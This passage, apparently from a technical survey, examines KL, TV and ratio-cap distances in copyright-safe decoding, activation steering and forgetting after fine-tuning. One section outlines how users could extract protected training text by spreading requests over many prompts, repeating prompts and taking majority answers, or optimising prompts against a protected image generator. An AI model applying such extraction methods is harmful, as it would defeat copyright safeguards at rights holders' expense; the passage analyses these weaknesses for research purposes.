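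Vyas and colleagues prove that KL gives a bound similar to the ratio cap if the logarithm of new/safe stays near its average. In the example, the logarithm is about 20 when the model copies and slightly below zero when it doesn't, so it is never near its average of 10. The ratio cap doesn't need this condition. It also covers any set of answers, including every paraphrase that a court would find too similar, although Vyas and colleagues think it may rule out some models that are arguably safe.

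To build such a model, they split the training data so that each protected work falls in only one half, and train a model on each half. To cap the ratio, they give each answer the smaller of the probabilities the two models assign it, then rescale. The smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV, as in the coupling argument, so no answer becomes more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as under either model. If each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and the two models otherwise agree, the combined model outputs neither text.

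This construction uses TV to measure lost quality and the ratio cap to check for copying, where a developer might have used one distance for both. If the two models are 0.01 apart in TV, the combined model is also within 0.01 of each, so little quality is lost. But that 1% could consist entirely of copied text, so the developer needs the ratio cap to establish that the copying has gone.

The KL version multiplies the two models' probabilities, takes the square root and rescales, which gives their geometric mean.

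### Anchored Decoding

Few developers have two equally good models trained on separate halves of the data. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, start from a large existing model and a small one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token they solve

minimise KL(new‖capable) subject to KL(new‖safe) ≤ k

With λ as the price of the constraint, the quantity to minimise is

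KL(new‖capable) + λ · KL(new‖safe)
= Σ new(y) · [(1 + λ) log new(y) − log capable(y) − λ log safe(y)]

Write w for 1/(1 + λ) and define

target(y) = capable(y)^w · safe(y)^(1 − w) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum then equals (1 + λ) · (KL(new‖target) − log Z), so, as in RLHF, the minimum is at new = target. This weighted geometric mean is the RLHF optimum with the safe model as the reference and log(capable/safe) as the reward. If the capable model is already within the budget, w is 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise the software searches for the w that uses the budget exactly.

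Suppose the capable model gives the next word of a memorised novel a probability of 95% and the safe model gives it 0.1%. If we treat all other words as one option, a budget of 1.5 nats puts a weight of w = 0.62 on the capable model, and the new model gives the word a probability of 31%. The capable model would reproduce ten such words in a row 60% of the time, and the new model about 7 times in a million. A ratio cap with the same budget would limit the probability of even the first word to 0.45%.

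### Spreading the budget over an answer

A fixed limit at every token wastes budget where the two models agree. He and colleagues therefore carry unused budget forward. With tokens numbered from 1, the limit at token t is

k_t = max(0, t · k − KL used so far − debt)

The software computes the debt from the prompt by taking log(capable/safe) for each token and averaging the five largest positive values. A high average suggests that the capable model has memorised the text. If k is 1.5 and the debt is 6, the first four tokens come from the safe model alone and the fifth has a limit of 1.5. If the fifth uses only 0.2, the unused 1.3 carries over and the sixth can use 2.8. The debt makes the method strictest at the start, where He and colleagues found that most copying begins.

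For every prompt, the safety theorem limits the reverse KL from the safe model, measured over whole answers, to k times the maximum answer length. Because the limit applies to the whole answer, it can still allow verbatim copying. With k = 1.5 and a maximum length of 200 tokens, the limit is 300 nats. If the safe model gives each token of a novel a probability of 5%, reciting 100 tokens uses all 300 nats. The theorem therefore allows an answer that opens with 100 tokens on which the two models agree and then recites 100 tokens of the novel with certainty.

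Solving the problem separately for each token also does not give the best distribution over whole answers, just as masking tokens differs from conditioning. He and colleagues accept this because the problem is too large to solve for whole answers.

### What the experiments found

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on passages from 16 novels still under copyright. In the pair below, the capable model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe one was TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained for the purpose. The models continued each passage for up to 200 tokens, and a language model rated fluency from 1 to 5. In a separate test, the researchers had models generate biographies and measured the share of claims that web searches supported.

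| k | Total budget | Longest copied run, in words | Fluency | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | – | 1.7 | 3.02 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 3.52 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.86 | 48% |
| 3 | 600 | 2.2 | 4.01 | 53% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.02 | 53% |
| 15 | 3,000 | 9.9 | 4.02 | 54% |
| Capable model alone | – | 10.7 | 4.04 | 52% |

At k = 1.5, the model copied hardly more than the safe model and kept most of the capable model's accuracy. It solved 48.8% of the programming problems, compared with 50.6% for the capable model and 1.8% for the safe one. Generation took about 1.1 times as long. These results are good, but they come from the token-by-token limits on ordinary prompts, and no one could have predicted them from a guarantee of 300 nats.

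He and colleagues also compared methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. For this pair, Anchored Decoding scored 53% for supported claims and 4.02 for fluency. TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model, scored 44% and 3.77. CP-Fuse, another method inspired by near access-freeness, scored 20% and 3.21, but its designers intended it for two equally capable models with separate training data.

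Replacing KL with the largest ratio gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. He and his colleagues prefer KL because courts look at the overall similarity of two works, so a worst-case limit on single tokens seems too strict. That argument is reasonable for usefulness but weaker for protection, because a ratio cap over whole answers limits the probability of any set of similar works, while a KL budget of this size does not.

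Neither distance distinguishes a memorised sentence from a rare fact, because in both cases the capable model assigns high probability to text that the safe model assigns low probability. When asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the safe model described an American member of the Black Eyed Peas. The biography still placed IU in Los Angeles at k = 0.5 and described her as South Korean only at k = 1. Accuracy also recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones. Copyright does not protect facts, so losing them is an off-target change, which a more knowledgeable safe model would reduce.

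### Copying within the rules

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data. This is not the Cohen who studied imitators of trusted people. One proof uses the construction that combines two models, each trained on half of the data. Suppose that, given a prompt describing only the subject of a poem, the first model outputs the poem with certainty, while the second, which was not trained on the poem, gives it a probability of one in a billion. The smaller of the two probabilities is one in a billion for the poem and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the poem every time.

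The original theorem still holds, because its limit depends on how far apart the two models are on that prompt. Here the limit allows the poem to become a billion times as likely, so it gives no protection. The user has done nothing wrong, since copyright does not cover a poem's subject.

A fixed limit for every prompt prevents this failure, but a user could still extract a protected text over many prompts. Suppose the safe model produces random bits and the ratio budget is 10 bits. A new model could answer prompt 1 with the first 10 bits of the text, prompt 2 with the next 10, and so on. Each answer stays within the budget, but 1,000 prompts recover 10,000 bits. Even with a budget below one bit, the model can make the correct bit slightly more likely, and a user can find it by repeating each prompt and taking the majority answer. Anchored Decoding also resets the budget for every answer,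 so its theorem does not limit what a user can collect over many answers.

These models are artificial, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. But there is some evidence from real models. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by a related method. By prompting it repeatedly with an image's original caption and keeping the closest match, they raised the chance of a copy from 0.4% to 13.6%. With prompts optimised for the attack, the chance rose from 8.5% to 77.4%. As Cohen points out, they changed the protective algorithm in a way its proof does not cover, and their attacker already had the image. Still, an 8.5% chance of a copy on a single try, from a prompt a few words long, is a problem in itself.

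### Objections from copyright law

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that near access-freeness misunderstands the law. The law allows two authors to write the same poem independently, but someone who copied a poem cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen largely concedes this. If an output matches a protected work, the defendant had access to that work through the model, whatever a safe model would have done. The definition can help only beforehand, by making such an output unlikely. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) similarly notes that the guarantee relates access to the probability of outputs and does not directly constrain copying. Vyas and colleagues had left open whether courts would accept their criterion, and He and colleagues say that theirs does not certify that a model is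 free of infringement.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran object that such guarantees are both too strict and too lenient. The guarantees discourage lawful uses, such as borrowing ideas, quoting fairly or reusing works in the public domain. They also fail when many other documents quote or adapt a protected passage, because removing the original leaves those documents in the safe model's training data. Cohen agrees with both points but replies that nobody proposed replacing copyright law with a formula. The second objection is more serious, because a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement can be too strict but not too lenient.

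### Protecting careful users

Cohen proposes a guarantee that applies to a user rather than to a single answer. It compares the real model with a "clean room", where the same user works with a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it. If the user's chance of copying the work in the clean room is at most β, the chance with the real model should also be below a stated limit, however many prompts the user writes.

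Differential privacy can provide this. It requires that adding or removing one training item makes no set of possible trained models more than e^ε times as likely. This is a cap on the largest ratio again, but it applies to the trained model and not to one answer, so it covers everything a user later does with that model. If no protected work is the source of more than one training item, the risk of copying is at most

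(e^ε · N + 1) · β

where N is the number of protected works represented in the data. (The full version adds a term for a small chance that the privacy guarantee fails.) With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, keeping the risk below 10% requires β to be about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million for this case, which does not fit the formula, and conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. At one in a million the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

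The approach suits small datasets better. Checking the sources of tens of thousands of fine-tuning items is expensive but feasible, while Cohen calls it hopeless for the data that large models first train on. Nobody, including the user, can measure β, so Cohen suggests a rule that doesn't require measuring it. The model's provider would pay for an infringing output if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could check in court.

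## Steering a model through its activations

The methods in the last two sections change a model's probabilities after the model has computed them. A developer can also change the activations from which it computes them. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers that serves as input to the next layer. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in many models with 8 billion parameters. The model also stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, it computes

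P(y) = exp(h · vector(y)) / Z

where h is the final activation, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is called the softmax.

A linear probe estimates from an activation h whether a text has some property, such as being toxic. Its score is β · h, where β is a vector fitted to activations from texts with and without the property. The simplest choice of β is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Steering adds a multiple of such a vector to the activations at one layer while the model generates text. The model's parameters stay the same, so a developer can switch steering off at any time.

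### How the distance picks the direction

Steering is a minimal intervention if the developer moves the activation as little as possible while reaching a target score c:

minimise D(new h, old h) subject to β · new h = c

If D is the Euclidean distance, the solution is to add a multiple of β, because movement at right angles to β adds length without changing the score. If D is a weighted squared distance δᵀMδ, where δ is the movement and M is a matrix of weights, the solution is to add a multiple of M⁻¹β.

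Suppose an activation has two numbers and the probe adds them up. To raise the score by 1, the Euclidean solution raises each number by 0.5. If the distance instead weights squared changes to the first number 100 times as heavily, the smallest change raises the first number by 0.01 and the second by 0.99. Its weighted squared size is 0.99, compared with 25.25 for the Euclidean solution. If the probe used only the first number, both distances would give the same change.

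Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the distance should reflect how much the model's output changes. In their example, a developer steers the word that follows "He is my" from male to female, so probability should move from "father" to "mother" and the probability of "friend" should stay the same.

To put numbers on this, let the final activation have two entries, and let the token vectors be (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0.5, 1) for "friend". The developer wants "mother" to be nine times as likely as "father". The probe is the difference between their vectors, (2, 0), whose score is the logarithm of the odds. Each distance gives a different edit:

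| Distance minimised | Father | Mother | Friend | Euclidean length | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | .600 | .100 | .300 | – | – | – |
| Euclidean | .050 | .451 | .499 | 1.99 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Forward KL | .070 | .630 | .300 | 2.17 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Reverse KL | .036 | .320 | .644 | 2.08 | 1.35 | 0.76 |

All three edits reach the target, but only the forward KL edit leaves "friend" at 30%. Vector addition raises it to 50% because the vector for "friend" happens to point slightly towards "mother".

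### Dual steering

KL has a simple geometric form under the softmax. Write A(h) for log Z, which is a convex function of the activation. Then

KL(P_h‖P_h′) = A(h′) − A(h) − slope of A at h · (h′ − h)

The right-hand side is how far A lies above its tangent at h, measured at h′. A distance of this form is a Bregman divergence. Half the squared Euclidean distance is also a Bregman divergence, with half the squared length in place of A.

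The gradient of A at an activation equals the average token vector, weighted by the model's probabilities. This average gives every output distribution a second set of coordinates, alongside the activation itself, and a straight line in one set is generally curved in the other. If one context calls for "Paris" and another for "Berlin", averaging their activations favours words that fit both contexts, such as "the". Averaging their second coordinates instead gives "Paris" and "Berlin" about half the probability each.

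For forward KL, the activation before steering comes first in the formula, so the part that depends on the new activation is A(new h) minus a linear term. Setting its slope to zero along the constraint gives

average token vector after = average token vector before + t · β

The forward KL solution therefore adds the probe vector too, but to the average token vector instead of to the activation. Park and colleagues call this dual steering. In the example, the average token vector moves from (−0.35, 0.3) to (0.71, 0.3), a step of 0.53 times the probe vector.

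Their main theorem explains why "friend" does not change. They sort the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens. The off-target distribution has one entry for each pair's total and one for each neutral token. Forward KL then splits into two parts:

KL(ref‖new) = (pairs' total under ref) · KL of the concept + KL of the off-target distribution

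The first part is constant because the target score fixes the KL of the concept and steering cannot alter the reference model's probabilities. Minimising forward KL therefore minimises off-target change. In the example, the first part is 0.7 × 1.58, or 1.11. The Euclidean edit adds 0.08 of off-target change and the reverse KL edit adds 0.24.

Reverse KL splits in the same way, except that the first part is multiplied by the pairs' total probability under the new model, which steering can reduce. In the example, the changed odds add 1.44 to the KL for each unit of probability on "father" or "mother", so moving probability to "friend" reduces this part. Park and colleagues show that vector addition is a reverse KL solution when the probe is applied to the average token vector instead of the activation, which helps explain why ordinary steering moves probability to unrelated words.

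The theorem assumes that the concept has the same odds in every pair. If "mother" is nine times as likely as "father", "sister" must be nine times as likely as "brother". It also assumes that activations with the same probe score always have the same concept probability. Park and colleagues found that the second assumption fails in practice, since their steered activations usually had a lower concept probability than natural activations with the same score.

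Adding β to the average token vector can give a point that no activation produces, because the average must lie between the vectors of actual tokens. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", a small change in probabilities cannot move the average towards "mother". The method therefore takes many small steps and slightly alters the cost matrix so that the first steps spread probability over more tokens.

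Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the open model Gemma-3-4B, using verb forms and English-to-French translation, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. Vector addition and dual steering both reached the target, but dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better. For example, when they steered verbs to the third person after text ending "to build and", vector addition gave much of the probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Vector addition did well when paired words had nearly all the probability at the start. The experiments changed only the final activation, whereas developers usually steer at earlier layers.

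### Steering at earlier layers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to earlier layers. (This Wang is also a newcomer to the story.) They need to know how a small change at an earlier layer affects the final activation. A matrix J, the Jacobian, records this: multiplying a change δ by J gives the resulting change in the final activation. A second matrix H, the Fisher information, is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. For a small change, KL in either order is about

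½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

The probe from the final layer also has to be carried back, which gives q = Jᵀβ. The cheapest change that raises the probe's score by ρ is then

δ = ρ · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

with a generalised inverse where G has none. If G is the identity matrix, this becomes ordinary vector addition along q. At the final layer it becomes a small step of dual steering.

G is extremely uneven. In GPT-2 Small, the directions that noticeably affect the output make up between about 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. For two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues estimate that there are fewer than ten such directions out of 4,096. Moving the activations in most directions therefore barely changes the output. But as in the two-number example, correcting the distance helps only if the probe reads both directions that strongly affect the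 output and directions that barely affect it.

The experiments steered verbs from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method had to raise the new form's share of the probability on verb pairs to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the methods are compared at the same change in the concept. The table gives each other method's off-target KL divided by FishBack's, as a median over the cases that both methods completed. The 8B columns cover early and middle layers.

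| Rival method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (adds the difference between two averages) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (adds the difference between two prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (changes selected parts of a layer) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT (learns its edit by training) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (rescales as well as shifts) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
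| FishBack with Euclidean distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the fairest test of the distance because only the distance changes. Applying H at earlier layers without the Jacobian also did worse than FishBack, by median factors of 1.35 to 3.56 on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, so the final layer's geometry cannot simply be reused there.

These are medians with a wide spread. CAA had the lower off-target KL in about 30% of cases, and FishBack's advantage mostly disappeared at the deepest layer tested in each 8B model. The comparisons also leave out cases where either method missed the target. At the earliest layer tested in GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13% of its targets, and FishBack reached about 70% on Qwen3-8B.

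The software also departs from the formula by mixing the exact direction with a fixed share of plain vector addition, because the exact direction alone can make very slow progress towards the target. The experiments test FishBack on verb endings and score it by KL divergence, the quantity it is built to minimise. An advantage on this test does not establish that FishBack would make a model less toxic with fewer lost abilities.

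### Who decides what is off-target

The two KL methods have nearly the same theorem but measure off-target change differently. Wang and colleagues drop all the paired tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compare the resulting distributions before and after steering. In the "He is my" example, only "friend" remains, so its rescaled probability is 100% both before and after. Their measure is zero for all three edits, including the one that more than doubles the original probability of "friend". Under Park and colleagues' definition, that edit has the most off-target change.

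Wang and colleagues tested only contexts whose three most likely next tokens all belonged to the pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. In these contexts, their measure has a weight of at most 30% in the quantity that the theorem minimises, and it cannot detect probability moving from paired to neutral words, which Park and colleagues set out to prevent. Wang and colleagues defend the measure by saying that it makes up most of the off-target change when the paired tokens have little of the probability, and that this was true throughout their tests, but their selection rule suggests the opposite.

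A designer also has to choose the pairs. Park and colleagues used more than 300 pairs of tokens, generated with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The list is uncontroversial for verb endings, but for gender, any movement between "brother" and "sister" would count as success if the designer had included that pair and as damage if not.

Safety concepts have no standard list of pairs. The polite counterpart of an insult could be a mild criticism, a compliment or silence. If steering for truthfulness makes a model say "I have no comment" more often, one designer may see this as part of being truthful, and another as a lost ability. KL measures the size of the change in both cases, but the designer has to decide which part is unwanted.

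### Following the model's natural activations

A distance can also favour activations that the model produces on its own. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve formed a loop, with the days in order.

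A straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts across this loop. When the researchers moved the activation along the line, probability jumped from one day to another that was not its neighbour, and sometimes went to unrelated words. When they followed the curve, it passed through Wednesday and Thursday. They then measured how far the outputs along each path were from a similar curve fitted to the model's ordinary output distributions:

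| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs. In another test, the model learned a grid of words from its prompt, and steering along one dimension of the grid barely changed the position along the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe three ways to measure the length of a path through a model's activations. The first treats movement the same everywhere, so the shortest paths are straight lines. The second counts movement as shorter where natural activations are common and longer where they are rare, so the shortest paths follow the curve of those activations. The third, as in FishBack, measures how far the output moves. They found that paths chosen for their outputs resembled the curve of natural activations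 more than straight lines did, although the match was loose in the case of ages.

The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so the results concern cases where a developer steers only part of the way. The tasks also had an obvious order, and nobody knows the corresponding order for honesty or harmfulness. A distance based on natural activations has a further drawback for safety, because it counts changes toward frequent behaviour as small and changes toward rare behaviour as large. If a model often gave harmful answers and seldom gave careful ones, the smallest interventions by this measure would move it from one harmful answer to another.

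### Moving and erasing whole groups

The methods so far move one activation to a target score. Optimal transport instead turns one group of activations, such as those from toxic texts, into another while minimizing the average squared Euclidean distance the activations move, as in a Wasserstein distance. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain that adding the difference between the two groups' averages to each activation is the optimal solution if both groups have normal distributions with the same covariance.

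If the shapes differ, the optimal map also has to stretch or shrink the group. Suppose activations are single numbers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for toxic texts, and an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for polite ones. Adding the difference between the averages moves an activation of 2 to 6, which is four standard deviations above the polite average. The optimal map moves it to 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is two standard deviations above.

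Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use a related method called COBRAS. It looks for the pattern of motion that turns the undesired group into the desired one while staying as close as possible, in KL, to random motion with no preferred direction. In practice, it pulls each activation towards nearby desired examples and pushes it away from nearby undesired ones. The KL here compares patterns of motion, so a small value does not mean the model's answers have changed little.

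Concept erasure is an older, related approach. LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) makes the smallest average squared change to a group of activations that prevents any linear probe from detecting the concept better than guessing. The same edit is the smallest for a broad class of squared distances, so a developer does not have to choose among them. However, erasure removes the distinction between toxic and polite text, whereas a developer who steers wants to move the model from one to the other. In 2024 Singh and colleagues applied the same least-squares approach to steering in Representation Surgery, one of the methods compared with FishBack above.

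### The length of an activation

COBRAS changes each activation's direction but keeps its length. Several other recent methods do the same, on the theory that direction encodes concepts and that an unusual length harms the generated text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested both ideas on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

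The results supported the first idea. Probes given only an activation's direction were about as accurate as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

Keeping the length fixed harmed the text when steering was strong. For example, a developer might want to raise the cosine between an activation of length 10 and the concept direction from 0.1 to 0.7. Almost all of the original activation is perpendicular to the concept direction, and this component has length 9.95. Adding the concept vector leaves this component unchanged and increases the activation's length to 13.9. Rotating the activation keeps its length at 10 but shrinks the perpendicular component to 7.1, which may erase information that the model needs.

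At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that rotation had left less room for other information, but they did not test this directly. They steered at only one layer of each model, about three quarters of the way through, and tried only four lengths. Still, two edits with about the same effect on the concept can do very different amounts of damage, and the edit that preserves the activations' length sometimes does more.

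### Side effects of steering towards safer behaviour

Dalili and colleagues compared eight methods for steering toxicity, truthfulness and helpfulness on four open models. The table shows toxicity, then perplexity, for three of the methods. SphericalSteer, like COBRAS, rotates activations without changing their length.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | SphericalSteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | .255 / 15.4 | .076 / 75.6 | .147 / 21.5 | .138 / 15.3 |
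| Mistral-7B | .207 / 18.5 | .167 / 18.9 | .099 / 21.3 | .096 / 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .218 / 18.6 | .152 / 19.6 | .123 / 23.0 | .107 / 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .194 / 22.2 | .119 / 28.2 | .129 / 68.5 | .114 / 23.8 |

CAA reduced toxicity by 70% on Falcon-7B, but perplexity rose fivefold. On Llama, it reduced toxicity by 30% and perplexity hardly rose. With SphericalSteer, quality collapsed on Qwen. Edits with the same geometry can therefore do little damage to one model's output and severely degrade another's.

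On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, steering for truthfulness made answers less informative. On Llama, SphericalSteer raised the share of truthful answers from 45% to 87%, but the share of informative answers fell from 98% to 76%. COBRAS reached 83% truthful and 85% informative. ITI changed both less, reaching 57% truthful and 96% informative. Dalili and colleagues rank the methods by a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness. COBRAS scores highest on all four models, but a developer who cared mainly about avoiding falsehoods could prefer SphericalSteer on Llama.

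Several methods fitted to TruthfulQA also weakened abilities unrelated to truthfulness. They lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, especially for Llama and Mistral. Some also lowered Mistral's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

COBRAS limits this damage with a gate that weakens steering when the prompt's activation is far from the examples used to fit the method. Removing the gate made COBRAS worse at unrelated tasks. Dalili and colleagues also added a simpler gate to CAA, SphericalSteer, COBRAS and a fourth method on Llama. All four then scored close to the unsteered model on mathematics and general knowledge, while their combined score on TruthfulQA fell by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points. Much of the unrelated damage therefore came from steering prompts that did not need it, and a better direction alone would not prevent that. But the gate in COBRAS depends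 only on the distance from the examples, so it also switches steering off for a harmful request unlike any of them.

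## Which distance predicts unintended damage

Steering Llama and Mistral towards truthfulness lowered their mathematics scores, and further training often has similar side effects. Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. If one distance reliably predicted such a loss, developers would have an empirical reason to prefer that distance.

### The search for a predictor

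*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. It tested both methods on each of four tasks, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

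To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed thousands of measurements, so they built a toy model that takes little compute to train. They trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For a digit, any answer of the same parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For each measure of how much the network had changed, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

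| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | .96 |
| Reverse KL | .93 |
| TV | .80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | .56 |
| Activations, two measures | .52 and .55 |
| Weights, three measures | .34 to .58 |

The output distances use only the digit images, which makes their connection to forgetting surprising. On old prompts, forward KL measures forgetting almost by definition, since it averages how much less likely the reference model's own answers have become. But nothing in the definition implies that forward KL on new prompts should predict losses on old ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why it would. If it does, a developer can monitor forgetting without listing everything the model could do before.

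The ranking is less decisive than the R² values make it appear. The values for the two KLs differ by only .03, and R² depends on the shape of the fitted curve as well as the strength of the relationship. TV cannot exceed 1, so it levels off when changes are large, and a quadratic may fit it badly even if TV orders the models correctly. The ranking also comes from the toy model alone. In the language models, forward KL had an R² of .71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower value to noisier estimates.

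### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose the toy network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. Different training labels would all make it perfectly accurate, at very different distances:

| Label for even digits | TV | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | .84 | 1.83 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | .68 | 1.14 |
| Any even digit, equally often | .20 | 0.22 |

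Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned networks on labels like those in the first two rows, and on "oracle" labels, which keep the correct digits in their original proportions, as in the last row. Fine-tuning on the oracle labels preserved more of the old task than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. What the network learned to output therefore mattered more than the algorithm that taught it. (The paper defines the oracle by forward KL, which is infinite here, as for any complete ban. These labels are still the limit of the forward KL solution as the permitted error shrinks to zero.)

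Reinforcement learning approaches this solution without an explicit objective to do so. It samples answers from the current model and reinforces the correct ones. As with a ban, keeping only the accepted samples is the closest edit in reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to the closest perfectly accurate model, under assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. Fine-tuning instead moves the model toward its labels, however far they are from the original model. On the chemistry task, reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers still caused little forgetting, while a method that learned from fixed sets of right and wrong answers caused about as much as fine-tuning. So the advantage came from training on the model's own samples rather than from learning from wrong answers.

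Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, illustrate the effect with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimising KL(target‖new), as fine-tuning does, reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.12, while minimising KL(new‖target) barely changed it. When the model had only one curve to move, the result reversed, and the overlap fell by 0.64 with KL(target‖new) and by 0.70 with KL(new‖target). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar two-curve model that fitting only new data drives the weight on the old curve to zero.

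Gentler training can have much the same effect. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use. Using a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on old tasks. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones. Scores on old tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher, whichever model had written the training text.

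These results contradict the idea that a model must learn from its own samples, but they are consistent with distance governing forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also tracked the size of the weight changes in several ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not, which supports the low scores for weight changes in the toy model.

### Weaker results in language models

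Chen and colleagues also tested forward KL directly, on models trained for instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Its correlation with the average loss on other tasks was only 0.52.

Pooling the tasks explains part of this. One model had a KL of 71 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic and lost nothing, while another had a KL of 3 after fine-tuning on general knowledge and lost 14 points. Within each task, KL and forgetting have correlations of 0.75 to 0.90 in the same published figures. But these correlations mostly reflect the difference between reinforcement learning, which had low KL and little forgetting, and fine-tuning, which had more of both. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models either on the original model's correct answers or on a larger model's. In four of the six comparisons between the two methods, the model with the higher KL forgot less.

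Other tests disagree with one another. *TMS* (2026) found that methods with a higher KL consistently forgot more. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from documents and found correlations from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the documents and the benchmark. However, each correlation used only six models, so even a correlation of 0.8 could be chance. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) already assumes the relationship between KL and forgetting in its theory.

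In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in which reinforcement learning gave a higher forward KL than fine-tuning but less forgetting. They measured KL on the old tasks, where the definition of forward KL makes the result hardest to dismiss. One possible reason for the result is that benchmarks count correct answers, and a model can change its wording a lot without getting more answers wrong. They suggest looking at internal circuits instead of KL. Their reinforcement-learning model kept about 68% of the attention heads in the original circuit, compared with 52% after fine-tuning. But they studied only one model, and they identified the circuit using chemistry questions, which were the new task.

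### From lost scores to lost safety

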